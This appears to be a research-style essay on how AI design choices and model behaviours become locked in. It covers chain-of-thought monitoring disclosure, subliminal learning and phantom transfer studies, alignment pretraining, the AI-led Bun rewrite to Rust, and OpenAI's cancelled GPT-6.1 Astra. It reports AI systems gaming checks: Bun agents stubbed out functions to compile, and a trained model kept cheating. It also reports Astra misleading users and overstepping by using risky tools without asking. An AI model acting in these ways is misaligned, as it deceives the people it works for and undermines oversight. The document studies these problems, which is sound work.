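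The proposal covers every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including unreleased prototypes, which are easier to abandon than released products. It also suggests comparing how much a new method improves silent reasoning with how much it improves overall ability. This could help with the dispute over Astra by showing whether a design change adds more silent reasoning ability than general progress does.

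Davies and Bearman, whose paper appeared in November, concentrate on the finished model. They want developers to report on five points:

- whether qualified outsiders can see the raw chains of thought and the relevant details of the architecture
- how readable the reasoning is
- whether it reflects what the model actually computed
- how many harmful actions the monitors miss
- how much better monitors do with the reasoning than without it

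They audited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and found that all three fully reported the last item and partly reported the other four. They conclude that reporting everything is feasible because at least one developer has reported on each item. The audit supports this only in part, since nobody has yet reported fully on four of the five. The companies also use different tests, so outsiders cannot easily compare their results.

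Secrecy is the main objection to both proposals. Rivals could use raw chains of thought to train their own models, and the text sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer omits. Anthropic has said it would generally seek to share architectural details highly relevant to a risk with outside evaluators, but that such details carry "a high risk of inadvertent leaks". Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to approved evaluators. Redwood Research thinks a verifier might not need to see the architecture and could rely on employee interviews and a whistleblower channel. Companies could also state a model's depth as a multiple of a known open-weight model's. Even that would reveal something, because a sudden doubling would prompt rivals to look for loops. Redwood Research accepts that its proposal involves giving up some intellectual property, but thinks the public interest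 justifies it.

The direct cost looks smaller. Redwood Research says ordinary AI models can already estimate depth from a description of the architecture. Developers could add the five indicators to the safety tests they already publish. Outside reviews and repeated experiments on unreleased prototypes would take more staff and computing power.

Publishing the figures would not oblige anyone to act on them. Davies and Bearman hope publication would make a decline embarrassing and reassure each company that its rivals are making the same sacrifices for readability. But as they acknowledge, OpenAI disclosed Astra's decline, drew heavy criticism for it and released the model anyway.

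## How one model's behaviour carries over to the next

If a model's behaviour carries over to the next model by default, rules that suited a chatbot could later govern a much more capable system that works for weeks at a time. Developers write their model specs expecting a bad habit to last no longer than the model that has it, because they can change a model's behaviour in one training run. OpenAI's spec covers models up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its constitution to change in important ways.

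Forethought describes four kinds of inertia that could have this effect:

- direct inertia, when an old model's outputs, or text that people write about it, become training data for a new one
- institutional inertia, when a company has put so much work into its present spec that it is reluctant to rewrite it
- user-and-developer inertia, when customers get used to a behaviour and build software that relies on it
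- norm-setting inertia, when the public comes to expect a behaviour and objects if a company changes it

Direct inertia is the only one that needs no human choice, and most of the experiments concern it.

### Old answers as training data

Companies often run a model on problems with checkable answers, keep the successful solutions and train the next model on them. The reasoning in these solutions can pass on other tendencies along with skill, even when the company selects solutions for being right. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers told a model to look for ways of cheating on its tasks, then kept only the reasoning from attempts in which it did not cheat. A second model trained on this reasoning still picked up the tendency to cheat, plausibly because the reasoning repeatedly mentioned the possibility.

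Forethought expects developers to overcome direct inertia fairly easily when a habit is specific and visible, because they can write training examples that show the opposite behaviour. A general attitude or a long-term goal could be much harder to change from one model to the next.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported a kind of transfer they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a certain animal and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in the right format, then trained a second model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student started as a copy of the same model and was not given the instruction. When they asked the student for its favourite animal, it often named the teacher's.

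How strongly a student model picks up its teacher's traits depends heavily on the training method. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher model that favoured cats. A student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time when training adjusted all its parameters, and 87% of the time when training adjusted only a very small add-on, using a common technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters, the smallest LoRA add-on has 8,000 numbers to train instead of 16 million.

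A toy example shows how numbers could carry a preference from one model to another. Suppose a teacher model and a student model each have two parameters, p and q, which start at 0. Each model's number output is p + q, and its fondness for cats is p. If the teacher's p rises to 1, so does its number output. Training on that output raises the student's p and q equally until they add up to 1, so each ends at 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's fondness for cats, although it has seen only numbers. In an unrelated model, fondness for cats might be p − q instead, and the same training would leave it at 0.

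Cloud's team proved a more general result of this kind for models with the same starting point, and found no transfer between models that started differently. They concluded that transfer required the teacher and student to share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, have since found transfer without a shared base model, though it is usually much weaker. They compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers. The first four rows of the table are for models with 160 million parameters from the Pythia family.

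| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting parameters, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting parameters, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting parameters and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

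These models are tiny, and nearly all the tests were about animals. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after training so long that it damaged the student model's language ability.

Researchers also dispute how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on context. One student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the test used the same standing instructions as the training, but in only 12.9% when the test had none, not far above the original 8.9%. Feng and colleagues dispute the claim about LoRA, having found that training all the parameters can also pass on a preference, though it takes vastly more data. Tang and colleagues also passed on a preference this way in a small model. The finding about context still stands,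 and suggests that a test can easily miss a preference.

How much behaviour carries over between frontier models depends largely on how a company makes the next one. If it pretrains the new model from fresh random parameters, the two models don't share a base, so number-like signals should transmit little of the old model's behaviour. If it builds several releases on one base, or trains specialists from one model and merges them, as the K2 Team did, conditions are closer to those in which the effect is strong.

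A newer training method may matter more. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Tang and colleagues used this method to pass on a preference for bears in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. The preference even passed between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations of Alibaba's models. Much of the signal was fairly obvious, however. In a simplified version of the method, transfer fell sharply when the team excluded animal names from the comparison, and almost none remained between two models of different sizes. A developer who knows what to look for could therefore block much of the transfer.

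### Sentiment that survives a filter

Number lists are an artificial kind of training data. In February 2026 Andrew Draganov and colleagues ran a test closer to ordinary practice. They instructed teacher models to favour a target, such as the United Kingdom or Catholicism, while answering everyday requests, then removed every answer that referred to it. One filter was a language model prompted with the target and instructed to flag even subtle hints of it. Student models trained on the remaining answers still came to favour the target, including students from a different model family.

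The bias leaves traces in the data that are visible only when thousands of answers are analysed together. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, subtracted the numbers for an unbiased model's answer to the same request, and averaged the differences over the whole dataset. They then found the 20 terms closest in meaning to that average. In one version of the test, the terms for a GPT-4.1 dataset biased towards the United Kingdom included "telly" and "bloke".

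The test works much better with an unbiased copy of the teacher for comparison than with other companies' models. With the unbiased copy, the 20 terms included something related to the bias for 97% of the datasets, and the false alarm rate was 7%. With other companies' models, the figures were 57% and 11%. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the two versions score 0.83 and 0.46. A company that reuses its own model's answers knows which model wrote them, but if the model has always had the bias, there is no unbiased copy to compare it with.

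### Stories about misbehaving AI

Old models can also affect new ones through what people write about them. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether text about AI changes how a model behaves. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in how their training data described AI, then gave each one thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. One of the actions was misaligned, meaning that the AI would deceive people, avoid shutdown or otherwise act against its developers' intentions.

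The team had written training documents about AIs in situations similar to some of the scenarios. It held out other scenarios to test whether any effect generalised. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

| Text about AI in the training data | Scenarios with related documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
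| Ordinary text plus about 1% on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus about 1% on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

What models read about AI clearly affected their behaviour. Text about good behaviour had a far larger effect than extra text about misbehaviour, which raised the rate of misbehaviour by six points on the scenarios it covered and not at all on others.

All four models then went through the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. Post-training left most of the difference between these two in place. But the model trained on extra text about misbehaviour ended up better behaved than the one without it, possibly because early exposure to bad conduct makes that conduct easier to target in later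 training. The result also depends on timing, as some ways of adding text about misbehaviour late in training made the finished model worse.

Post-training at a frontier company would probably remove more of the effect than Tice and colleagues' did, because theirs used no reinforcement learning and its safety examples mostly concerned people misusing a model rather than a model pursuing its own aims. Their test also had models choose between two written options, which is very different from acting in the world.

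### Why a new model might resemble the old one

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) offer a general explanation for such results. They suggest that in pretraining, a model learns to imitate the people, fictional characters and AI systems that appear in its data. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which users talk to. Every training example is evidence about what kind of character the Assistant is.

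This would explain emergent misalignment. Researchers trained a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and it began to express a wish to harm people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Assistant is conscientious with probability 0.95 and malicious with probability 0.05. A conscientious programmer leaves a security hole in one answer in 100, and a malicious one does so in one in two. After one insecure answer, the probability of malice is 0.025/(0.025 + 0.0095), or about 72%. If the request had asked for insecure code, both characters would have supplied it and the probability would have stayed at 5%. Consistent with this, researchers found that adding such a request to the same examples prevented the wider misbehaviour.

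Written descriptions can have a similar effect. Another team trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin answers in German. The model then answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training data contained no examples of such replies. A new model could therefore plausibly pick up habits from what people write about "Claude" or "ChatGPT", as Forethought suggests, though post-training might remove most of them.

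Forethought also uses the persona model to predict that successive models will resemble each other. Training a new model on an old one's answers provides evidence that the new Assistant is the sort of character who would write them. A correct proof is weak evidence, because many different characters could have written it, but weak evidence can add up. If a character like the old model is only 1% more likely than some other character to write each answer, a thousand independent answers multiply the odds in favour of the first character by 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Real answers are not independent and training does not follow Bayes' rule exactly, so the effect could be much weaker.

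Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour this account covers. If the account is right, it also helps a developer who wants to change that behaviour, since new examples of a different character count as evidence too.

### The assistant that came from a prompt

The Assistant began as a quick, improvised way to study how a future AI assistant might behave, before any such product existed. In 2021, Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic prompted a model that could only continue text with fourteen sample conversations in which an AI assistant helped a person, and the model continued the pattern.

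In a 2025 essay called "the void", the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that this character became the template for those that followed. After the release of ChatGPT, the internet filled with conversations between people and assistants, and later models learned from them what an AI assistant sounds like. The writer's main complaint is that the original character was nearly empty. Its creators had specified that it was helpful and harmless but hardly anything else, so models had to fill in the rest from material about AI in their training data, including stories in which it turns on people.

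Consistent with this argument, Marks and colleagues found that when they started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model said the goal was making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. They think it extremely implausible that post-training would have encouraged that goal. To address the general problem, they propose adding better fictional AIs to the training data. Tice and colleagues, who credit the essay as an influence, found that this works in small models.

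Their success suggests that the assistant character is not locked in, although its details do look path-dependent. Anthropic, for instance, still formats conversations as a dialogue between a human and an assistant. But companies would probably have built helpful assistants anyway, because customers wanted them and voice assistants such as Alexa already existed. It is also unclear what the better alternative would have been in 2021, so it is hard to call the thin early character a remediable error.

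### Companies, customers and the public

A company's current spec is a compromise between its lawyers, engineers, safety researchers and executives, and renegotiating it takes time. Forethought adds that companies may adapt their training methods to the general style of the spec, which would make a spec built on rules hard to replace with one built on character. The people who wrote the spec may also be attached to it. The best reason for caution is that a company has used its current spec in billions of conversations and knows roughly where it fails, whereas a new one could fail in unfamiliar ways. These pressures favour small edits over a fresh start, and might be strongest if AI progress became very fast. But they mainly affect a company's willingness to change its spec, and a serious enough fault can override them.

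Outside developers write software that relies on a model's habits. Most models refuse plainly harmful requests, so a business that builds on one may not install its own filter. If a new model refused less, the business would have to add one. Forethought compares such expectations to technical standards like web error codes, which persist because so many programs depend on them. However, this inertia applies only to existing uses, and the most important uses of AI may not have begun.

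Ordinary users also resist change. The best-known case is GPT-4o, which OpenAI removed from ChatGPT in August 2025 when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, including some who treated GPT-4o as a companion, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. OpenAI withdrew it again in February 2026, saying that only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. It also said that the complaints had influenced the personality of later models.

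The protest therefore delayed the withdrawal by about six months. The low usage figure understates people's attachment, since they had to pay for the model and pick it from a menu. Still, OpenAI was able to retire a model that some customers loved. Part of its manner may have carried over to later models, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to reproduce what people missed. That would be a product decision, which the company could reverse in a later training run.

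Public expectations can preserve good behaviour as well as bad. Forethought gives the example of impartiality. If everyone expects models not to favour the government of the day or the company that made them, a model that did so would cause a scandal. Without that expectation, people might not notice. The strength of this effect is hard to predict. It could grow if only a few companies can train frontier models or if specs become a political issue, but it could weaken if many companies offer models with different characters.

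### An agent that kept its memories

Behaviour can also persist through files outside the model. An agent often has one file that describes its character and another that stores memories, and both affect what it does next. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested the effect of restoring the character file but not the memories.

The agent ran on gpt-4.1-mini, and its original description told it to be careful and open about uncertainty. Tallam replaced this with one that called for quick, decisive answers, then had simulated users say that they valued speed over completeness. The agent could store these remarks in its memory. Finally, he put the original description back and left the memory alone. A larger model, gpt-4.1, rated the answers to five tasks, such as whether to approve a vague contract under time pressure. On a scale from 1 to 7 for decisiveness, the average scores were:

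| Description | Memory | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Empty | 2.0 |
| New | Empty | 7.0 |
| New | Filled under the new description | 7.0 |
| Original, restored | Filled under the new description | 5.4 |

The new description had raised the score by 5.0. After the original description was restored, the score was still 3.4 above its starting value, so 68% of the shift remained.

Tallam calls the experiment preliminary. It used one small model, five tasks he made himself and another model as the judge, which saw the agent's current description. He also never filled the memory while the agent had its original description. The stored remarks openly asked for speed, so they might have made the agent just as hasty if nobody had edited its description. The 0.68 may therefore reflect the agent doing what its users asked more than any lasting effect of the edit.

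Emptying the memory would have easily undone the shift, because the model's parameters never changed, but in practice people may not think to do it. A company that moves an agent to a new model will often want to keep its memories because they are useful, and old habits could move with them.

### What could erase an early character

A habit passed from each model to the next should fade unless something renews it. After five generations, about 3% of the habit would remain if each model passed on half of it, and about 59% if each passed on nine tenths. However, text from old models stays on the internet, so a new model can also learn the habit directly from a much earlier one.

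Developers can speed up the fading with little extra training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of training on text about well-behaved AI by adding a short stage at the end of pretraining, using about a tenth as much of that text. After post-training, the model trained this way chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that had seen such text throughout pretraining. The short stage did not require a new pretraining run, though average scores on tests of ability fell by about two points.

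Retraining may also fix a fault only in the situations that developers check. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that in 2025 work by Anthropic, standard safety training made a broadly misaligned model behave well in chat-like conversations, but the model still misbehaved when it acted as an agent. Some methods even make a fault worse. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, studied techniques that train a model to give similar answers to related questions. In 108 models with deliberately implanted faults, these techniques generally reduced cheating on tasks but increased sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

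Competition may do more than any single training method to erase the character given to early models. MacAskill and Davidson (2026) raise this objection to their own view, in *The importance of AI character*, that the choice of character matters. Companies must satisfy customers, armies and governments, which could push every model towards the same profitable behaviour. Users can also ignore a model's advice, instruct it to act differently or retrain it. If these pressures override the decisions made today, those decisions will hardly matter.

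MacAskill and Davidson reply that these pressures still leave companies considerable freedom to choose how their models behave. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ noticeably, and all have found customers. Users often don't know exactly what they want and would accept many kinds of answer, for instance when they ask whom to vote for. Some improvements would also cost a company almost nothing. For example, constitutional crises are so rare that the market puts little pressure on how a model behaves in one, but that behaviour could matter enormously.

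They also argue that the pressures depend on history. People who first meet AIs with ethical commitments may be shocked by one that helps with anything legal, while people who first meet AIs that follow orders may resent one that objects. Companies would then build what people had learned to expect, and regulation could reinforce that choice. Either outcome could be stable, even if everyone started with the same preferences, as in Arthur's model of competing technologies.

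This argument is plausible, but MacAskill and Davidson offer no measurements to support it. It also assumes that public opinion is easy to influence now and will be much harder to influence later. Their own examples, such as nuclear power and the pesticide DDT, show that people can reverse their views after a technology is in wide use. The argument is stronger for behaviour in rare situations, because customers won't complain about a fault they never encounter, and a developer who tests mainly common requests may unknowingly copy the fault into one model after another.

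## Whether AI makes poor designs easier or harder to undo

A developer that finds a fault still has to pay to fix it. Much of the cost has always been skilled programmers' time, and AI now does a growing share of their work. If AI makes it cheap enough to switch designs, those that were locked in a few years ago may become replaceable.

### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

Bun is a program that runs and packages software written in JavaScript, the main programming language of the web. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, runs on it. Jarred Sumner began writing Bun in 2021 in Zig, a language that, like C, makes programmers manage memory themselves. Memory faults kept appearing, even though the team tested every change for them.

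Bun's reliance on Zig was an ordinary case of lock-in. By 2026 Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year to rewrite it by hand, with no new features or security fixes for users in the meantime. He says the team would never have done that. The team planned to stay with Zig and adopt stricter coding rules, although Sumner knew that Rust would catch many of the faults automatically.

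In May 2026 Sumner had a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, do the rewrite instead. It took 11 days and would have cost a customer about $165,000, which is roughly a year's base salary for one engineer at a mid-tier American company, according to *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Three such engineers would have cost three times as much, not counting the lost year of improvements. Sumner has a stake in this account, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him.

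He first spent three hours with Claude working out how to translate common Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. He tried the guide on three of Bun's 1,448 Zig files before starting on the rest. At the peak, 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each file, one copy translated the code, two looked for mistakes and another made the corrections. The reviewers saw the new code but not the translator's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong.

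At first none of the code worked. Rust's compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents used as a to-do list. Then they used Bun's own tests, which make over a million checks. The team had written these tests in TypeScript rather than Zig, so they could run on both the old and new versions. Within two days of the first full run, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

The agents also made mistakes that a human team probably wouldn't make. Some discarded each other's unsaved work. When Sumner asked for code that compiled, some replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. He corrected the instructions each time and let the agents redo the work.

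### What the port did not change

Sumner reports 19 known faults that the rewrite introduced, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, one line checked a condition and also updated a list of files. Zig ran it in every version of the program, but Rust left it out of the version that users receive, so the list stopped updating. About 4% of the new code is in "unsafe" blocks, which allow operations that Rust's compiler cannot check.

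The 11 days cover the work until the tests passed. Claude Code began using the Rust version in June, and Willison (2026) confirmed this in July by finding the names of 563 Rust files in his copy. Other users could install a preview by July. The first stable release, *Bun 1.4* (jarred, ciro and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 August, about three months after the rewrite was finished.

The new version of Bun seems to have removed some old faults. Prisma, an outside company that uses Bun, ran the same script on both versions. The old one passed 900 megabytes of memory after about 96 rounds, while the new one peaked at about 118 megabytes over 4,096 rounds.

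Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, is unconvinced. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust the old tests to check a million lines of new code when they had missed the bugs that Sumner complained about. He also says that some of the advertised gains had little to do with Rust. The team reduced the program's size through separate work that it could have done in Zig, and Zig already supported the optimisation that made the new version faster. In his view, Bun mainly needed its engineers to spend more time finding bugs.

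Kelley is not neutral either, but he is right about the tests. They cannot show that the new program behaves like the old one in situations they don't cover. Rust's compiler does its own checks, so changing the language could still remove faults that the tests had missed.

The port's more important limitation for the question of lock-in is that Sumner deliberately kept Bun's architecture, and the agents copied some of its mistakes along with it. One was a counting error that real projects had never triggered in the old version. The agents then made a related table smaller, real projects filled it, and the program crashed. AI labour therefore made it easier to leave the inherited language, but the structure stayed. Changing the structure as well would have required new tests, and somebody would have had to decide what they should check.

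The software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quotes, draws a broader conclusion: "Programming languages used to be LOCK IN, and they're increasingly not so." He thinks Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two, and that Rust is just as expendable as Zig was. That may be too optimistic, because Rust suited the agents unusually well. Its compiler reported many of their errors, and agents moving code from Rust to Zig would not have had that help.

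### Why training and chips are harder to replace

Gergely thinks others could repeat the port if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code and an extremely thorough set of tests, and are willing to spend a lot on AI before knowing how well it will work.

A training pipeline usually fails the second condition. Sumner's agents could learn within minutes whether a change had worked. A developer who replaces part of a training recipe may need an expensive experiment to find out, and MiniMax's hybrid models looked as good as full-attention models until the company tried them at a larger scale. Suppose that replacing a component takes ten months, four for programming and six for waiting on experiments. If AI does the programming ten times faster, the job still takes 6.4 months. Faster programming may even lengthen the wait, because more experiments would need the same chips.

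The target is also less clear. The old version of Bun defined what the new one should do, but making a model more honest means getting behaviour that the old model did not have. Tests for honesty exist, but a model can pass them and still mislead people in situations the tests don't cover.

Chips take even longer. If a new generation takes three years and design accounts for one of them, instant design would leave two for manufacture and construction. Coding agents can help more with the software that ties a developer to one maker's chips. Like the Bun port, this work has a clear test that is easy to run, because low-level code should produce almost the same numbers on either chip. Coding agents could therefore let a developer switch between existing chips much sooner than the developer could get a new kind.

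These obstacles would shrink if AI could also do the research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise that work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it. OpenAI said in the same month that it had built an "automated research intern" able to do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set the priorities. Both claims are self-reported, and neither company separates research that replaces an old design from research that improves it, a crucial difference for lock-in.

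### Better tools for the present method

When AI makes existing methods more productive, people have more to lose by abandoning them. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* raises this risk for science in general. A model trained on present knowledge will also tend to produce ideas close to it. The paper claims that the overwhelming majority of AI work in science reinforces existing frameworks, but gives no figures.

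It also gives reasons to think AI could make poor designs easier to undo. The training text includes methods that people abandoned and problems they failed to solve, so an AI system might match a forgotten method with a current problem. AI also has no career to protect and no years of training in one method to give up. Even so, a language model can pick up human preferences from its training text, where popular methods appear more often and with more praise.

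Whether AI helps or hinders a switch depends on what it speeds up. In the invented example below, a new method would produce 14 units of useful work a year, but the team produces nothing during the changeover. The last column shows how long the new method must stay in use, counting from the start of the changeover, for the team to make up the lost work.

| What AI does | Yearly output of present method | Time to change over | Years until switching pays |
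|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 2 years | 7 |
| Shortens the changeover | 10 | 6 months | 1.75 |
| Improves the present method | 13 | 2 years | 28 |
| Both | 13 | 6 months | 7 |

In the last row, the two effects cancel out exactly. For Bun, the changeover shrank from about a year to 11 days, and Claude can write both Zig and Rust, so the balance clearly favoured switching. For a new model architecture, the balance could easily favour keeping the transformer, because AI has thousands of papers on it to learn from, while the changeover still requires slow experiments.

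The same thing can happen with programming tools. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* predicts new path dependencies as AI takes over more of the production of software. It notes that specifications, code, tests and records of past runs are becoming resources that agents use in later work. A design with a long history has more of all of these. A design can therefore win because coding agents have better skills and tools for it, which has been called the "software engineering lottery", after Hooker's hardware lottery. The process resembles Arthur's increasing returns, with agents in place of the early adopters. A team picks the library its agent handles best, the agent produces more code that uses it, and the next model is trained on that code.

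The designs that win this lottery can be good ones. Agents benefit from strict compilers and thorough tests, as the Bun port showed, so the lottery may favour software that is easier to check. New designs with few examples would be at a disadvantage, including any that are safer. The size of that disadvantage is uncertain, because an agent can read the manual for a new library in seconds, and a developer who wants to promote one can have AI write the missing examples.

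### Model specs when there is no time to think

AI may also shorten the time people have to reconsider a design. Forethought worries that if one model followed another very quickly, hurried staff might keep the previous model spec as a safe default.

Suppose a company needs four months to rewrite, test and approve a spec. If it releases a model every year, each one can have a new spec. If it releases a model every month, it releases three under the old spec before the new one is ready. The third may be far more capable than any model the old spec's writers had in mind.

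AI could help by drafting a new spec and testing it in thousands of simulated conversations. But the models doing this work would have acquired their standards of good behaviour from training under the old spec, so they might rate its mistakes favourably. People would still have to settle the disputed questions, and faster models would not make them quicker at it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and was better at completing complex jobs alone, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. But in internal tests it sometimes misled users about what it had done, continued when it should have asked first, and used outside tools when that could be risky. Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*,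 relaying press reports, says it showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between wanting a model to respect its limits and wanting it to keep working when a task gets hard. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation on 28 September and gave no new date for the model.

Digital Trends reports that OpenAI still hopes to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model while it investigates what caused the problems. A company can cancel a release with one decision and restart post-training within weeks, but replacing the base model means repeating the most expensive stage of training.

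Reusing the base is reasonable if the fault arose in post-training. Suppose post-training costs 10, pretraining costs 100, and there is a 20% chance that the fault lies in the base. Redoing both stages costs 110. Repeating post-training first, and redoing both stages only if that fails, costs 10 + 0.2 × 110 = 32 on average. This calculation assumes that OpenAI's tests would reveal whether the fault was still there. If they missed it, several later models could inherit it. Hidden preferences also pass most easily between models that share a base.

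The cancellation is evidence that competition doesn't always force a company to release a flawed product. It came weeks after a major launch and ahead of the company's developer conference, when a new model would have been commercially useful. It is weaker evidence about deeper layers, where a company would have to give up much more.

### When a flaw could have very long effects

Even a fault that passes through several generations of models would normally last for years, not centuries. MacAskill, in a 2025 essay on persistent path-dependence, considers what could make an early event matter for far longer. He lists several developments that he thinks fairly likely within the lifetimes of people now alive:

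- AI systems could enforce the rules of an institution indefinitely, without the gradual drift that comes from replacing staff and reinterpreting old documents.
- One group could gain power over the whole world, leaving no outside rival to upset its arrangements.
- The first immortal beings, perhaps digital ones, could hold on to their positions and opinions. At present, societies change partly because old leaders die.
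- People could design new beings on a large scale and choose values for them that match their own.
- People could alter their own preferences in lasting ways, including the preference for keeping an open mind.
- Settlers could claim other star systems, and might keep them permanently if defence is easier than attack over such distances.

The main objection is that most early effects fade, because later events outweigh them or people notice a bad arrangement and change it. A medieval official who chose a poor tax system has little predictable influence on life today. If a flaw has a 10% chance of removal each year, it has about a 35% chance of lasting ten years and less than a 1 in 30,000 chance of lasting a hundred. For a flaw to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly chance of removal could be no higher than about 1 in 1.4 million.

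The objection therefore works well for ordinary engineering choices. MacAskill replies that the yearly chance of change could fall below its historical level, because each development on his list removes something that used to cause change. This seems right in principle, but it is much less certain that any of them would work reliably enough. A war, a technical fault or a decision by its founders could still end an institution that relies on AI for enforcement.

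Even if such mechanisms are possible, a poor engineering choice leads to a lasting outcome only if several other things happen:

1. The flaw survives repeated retraining and redesign until AI systems have real influence over society.
2. It affects something that matters in the long run, such as the systems' aims or whom they obey.
3. People fail to notice it, or notice it and cannot or will not repair it in time.
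4. The flawed systems help to set up something durable, for instance by designing their successors or enforcing a constitution.
5. No rival, disaster or change of mind later undoes the result.

If each of the five steps had a 50% chance given the ones before it, the whole sequence would have about a 3% chance. At 10% each, the chance would be 1 in 100,000. Nobody knows the right figures, and multiplying separate estimates for each step would be a mistake because the steps are not independent. For example, a flaw that makes a model hide its aims is both harder to notice and more likely to survive retraining.

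The steps also apply differently to the designs discussed so far. The transformer's waste of computing power almost certainly fails at step 2, since a more expensive AI system has much the same aims as a cheaper one. A disposition that passes from one model to the next is more likely to meet step 2 because it could affect what later systems try to do. Unreadable reasoning would make step 3 more likely for every other flaw, and its effects could last even if it were temporary. If developers gave up readable reasoning for ten years and then restored it, a flaw they missed in that time might already have shaped a lasting institution.

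## What developers can do to keep design choices reversible

A developer can seldom tell in advance which of its choices will have lasting effects, but it can influence how hard each one will be to undo. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new design has a 70% chance of being good, which is worth 10, and a 30% chance of being bad, which is worth −20. Committing to it now is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the developer could first learn whether the design was good, and drop it if it was bad, the average would be 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Learning before committing is therefore worth up to 6, so any delay or extra engineering that makes it possible is worthwhile if the drawbacks amount to less than that.

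If a bad design loses only 2, committing now is worth 6.4. Learning first is still worth 7, so the developer should give up at most 0.6 to learn first.

Instead of waiting, the developer could adopt the design now and make it easy to remove. If the design's faults show before they do harm, adopting it is worth 7 − 0.3u, where u is the loss from having to remove a bad design. That is 6.7 when u is 1, almost as good as waiting, but only 1 when u is 20, no better than committing blindly.

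Developers should therefore be most careful with choices that are both dangerous and hard to undo. A clumsy format for connecting models to tools is hard to change once thousands of programs use it, but it rarely hurts anyone. Badly written standing instructions can be dangerous, though a developer can rewrite them in a day. Latent reasoning could become both dangerous and hard to undo, because it hides other faults and developers will be less willing to reverse it as customers come to rely on the savings.

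### Collingridge's dilemma

The example assumes that a developer can learn about a design before committing to it. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that this is often impossible. People can't easily predict a technology's effects until it is in wide use, and by then so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. This is known as Collingridge's dilemma.

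Because prediction is unreliable, Collingridge advised people to favour decisions that are easy to correct later over attempts to pick the best design in advance. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, trace the dilemma to assumptions about timing, knowledge and who has the power to act, and doubt that these still hold for modern technology.

In AI, the assumption about knowledge is only partly true. Developers can test small models and unreleased prototypes, and can calculate a design's opaque serial depth before training. But some effects appear only in use, such as users' attachment to GPT-4o or a model's behaviour in a rare crisis. Uncertainty may also remain after wide use. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, for example, people still disagreed about how much its architecture had reduced monitorability. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law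 review article, describes the tension between knowledge and control as deeper than in Collingridge's version, and points to an account that gives uncertainty a more explicit role.

### Replaceable parts and saved copies

If the parts of a system communicate through a fixed, documented interface, a developer can replace one part without changing the rest. Ordinary software provides good evidence for this. Google was able to add Rust to Android piece by piece because Rust code can work alongside C++. The agents that rewrote Bun could check their work because Bun's tests did not depend on the old language.

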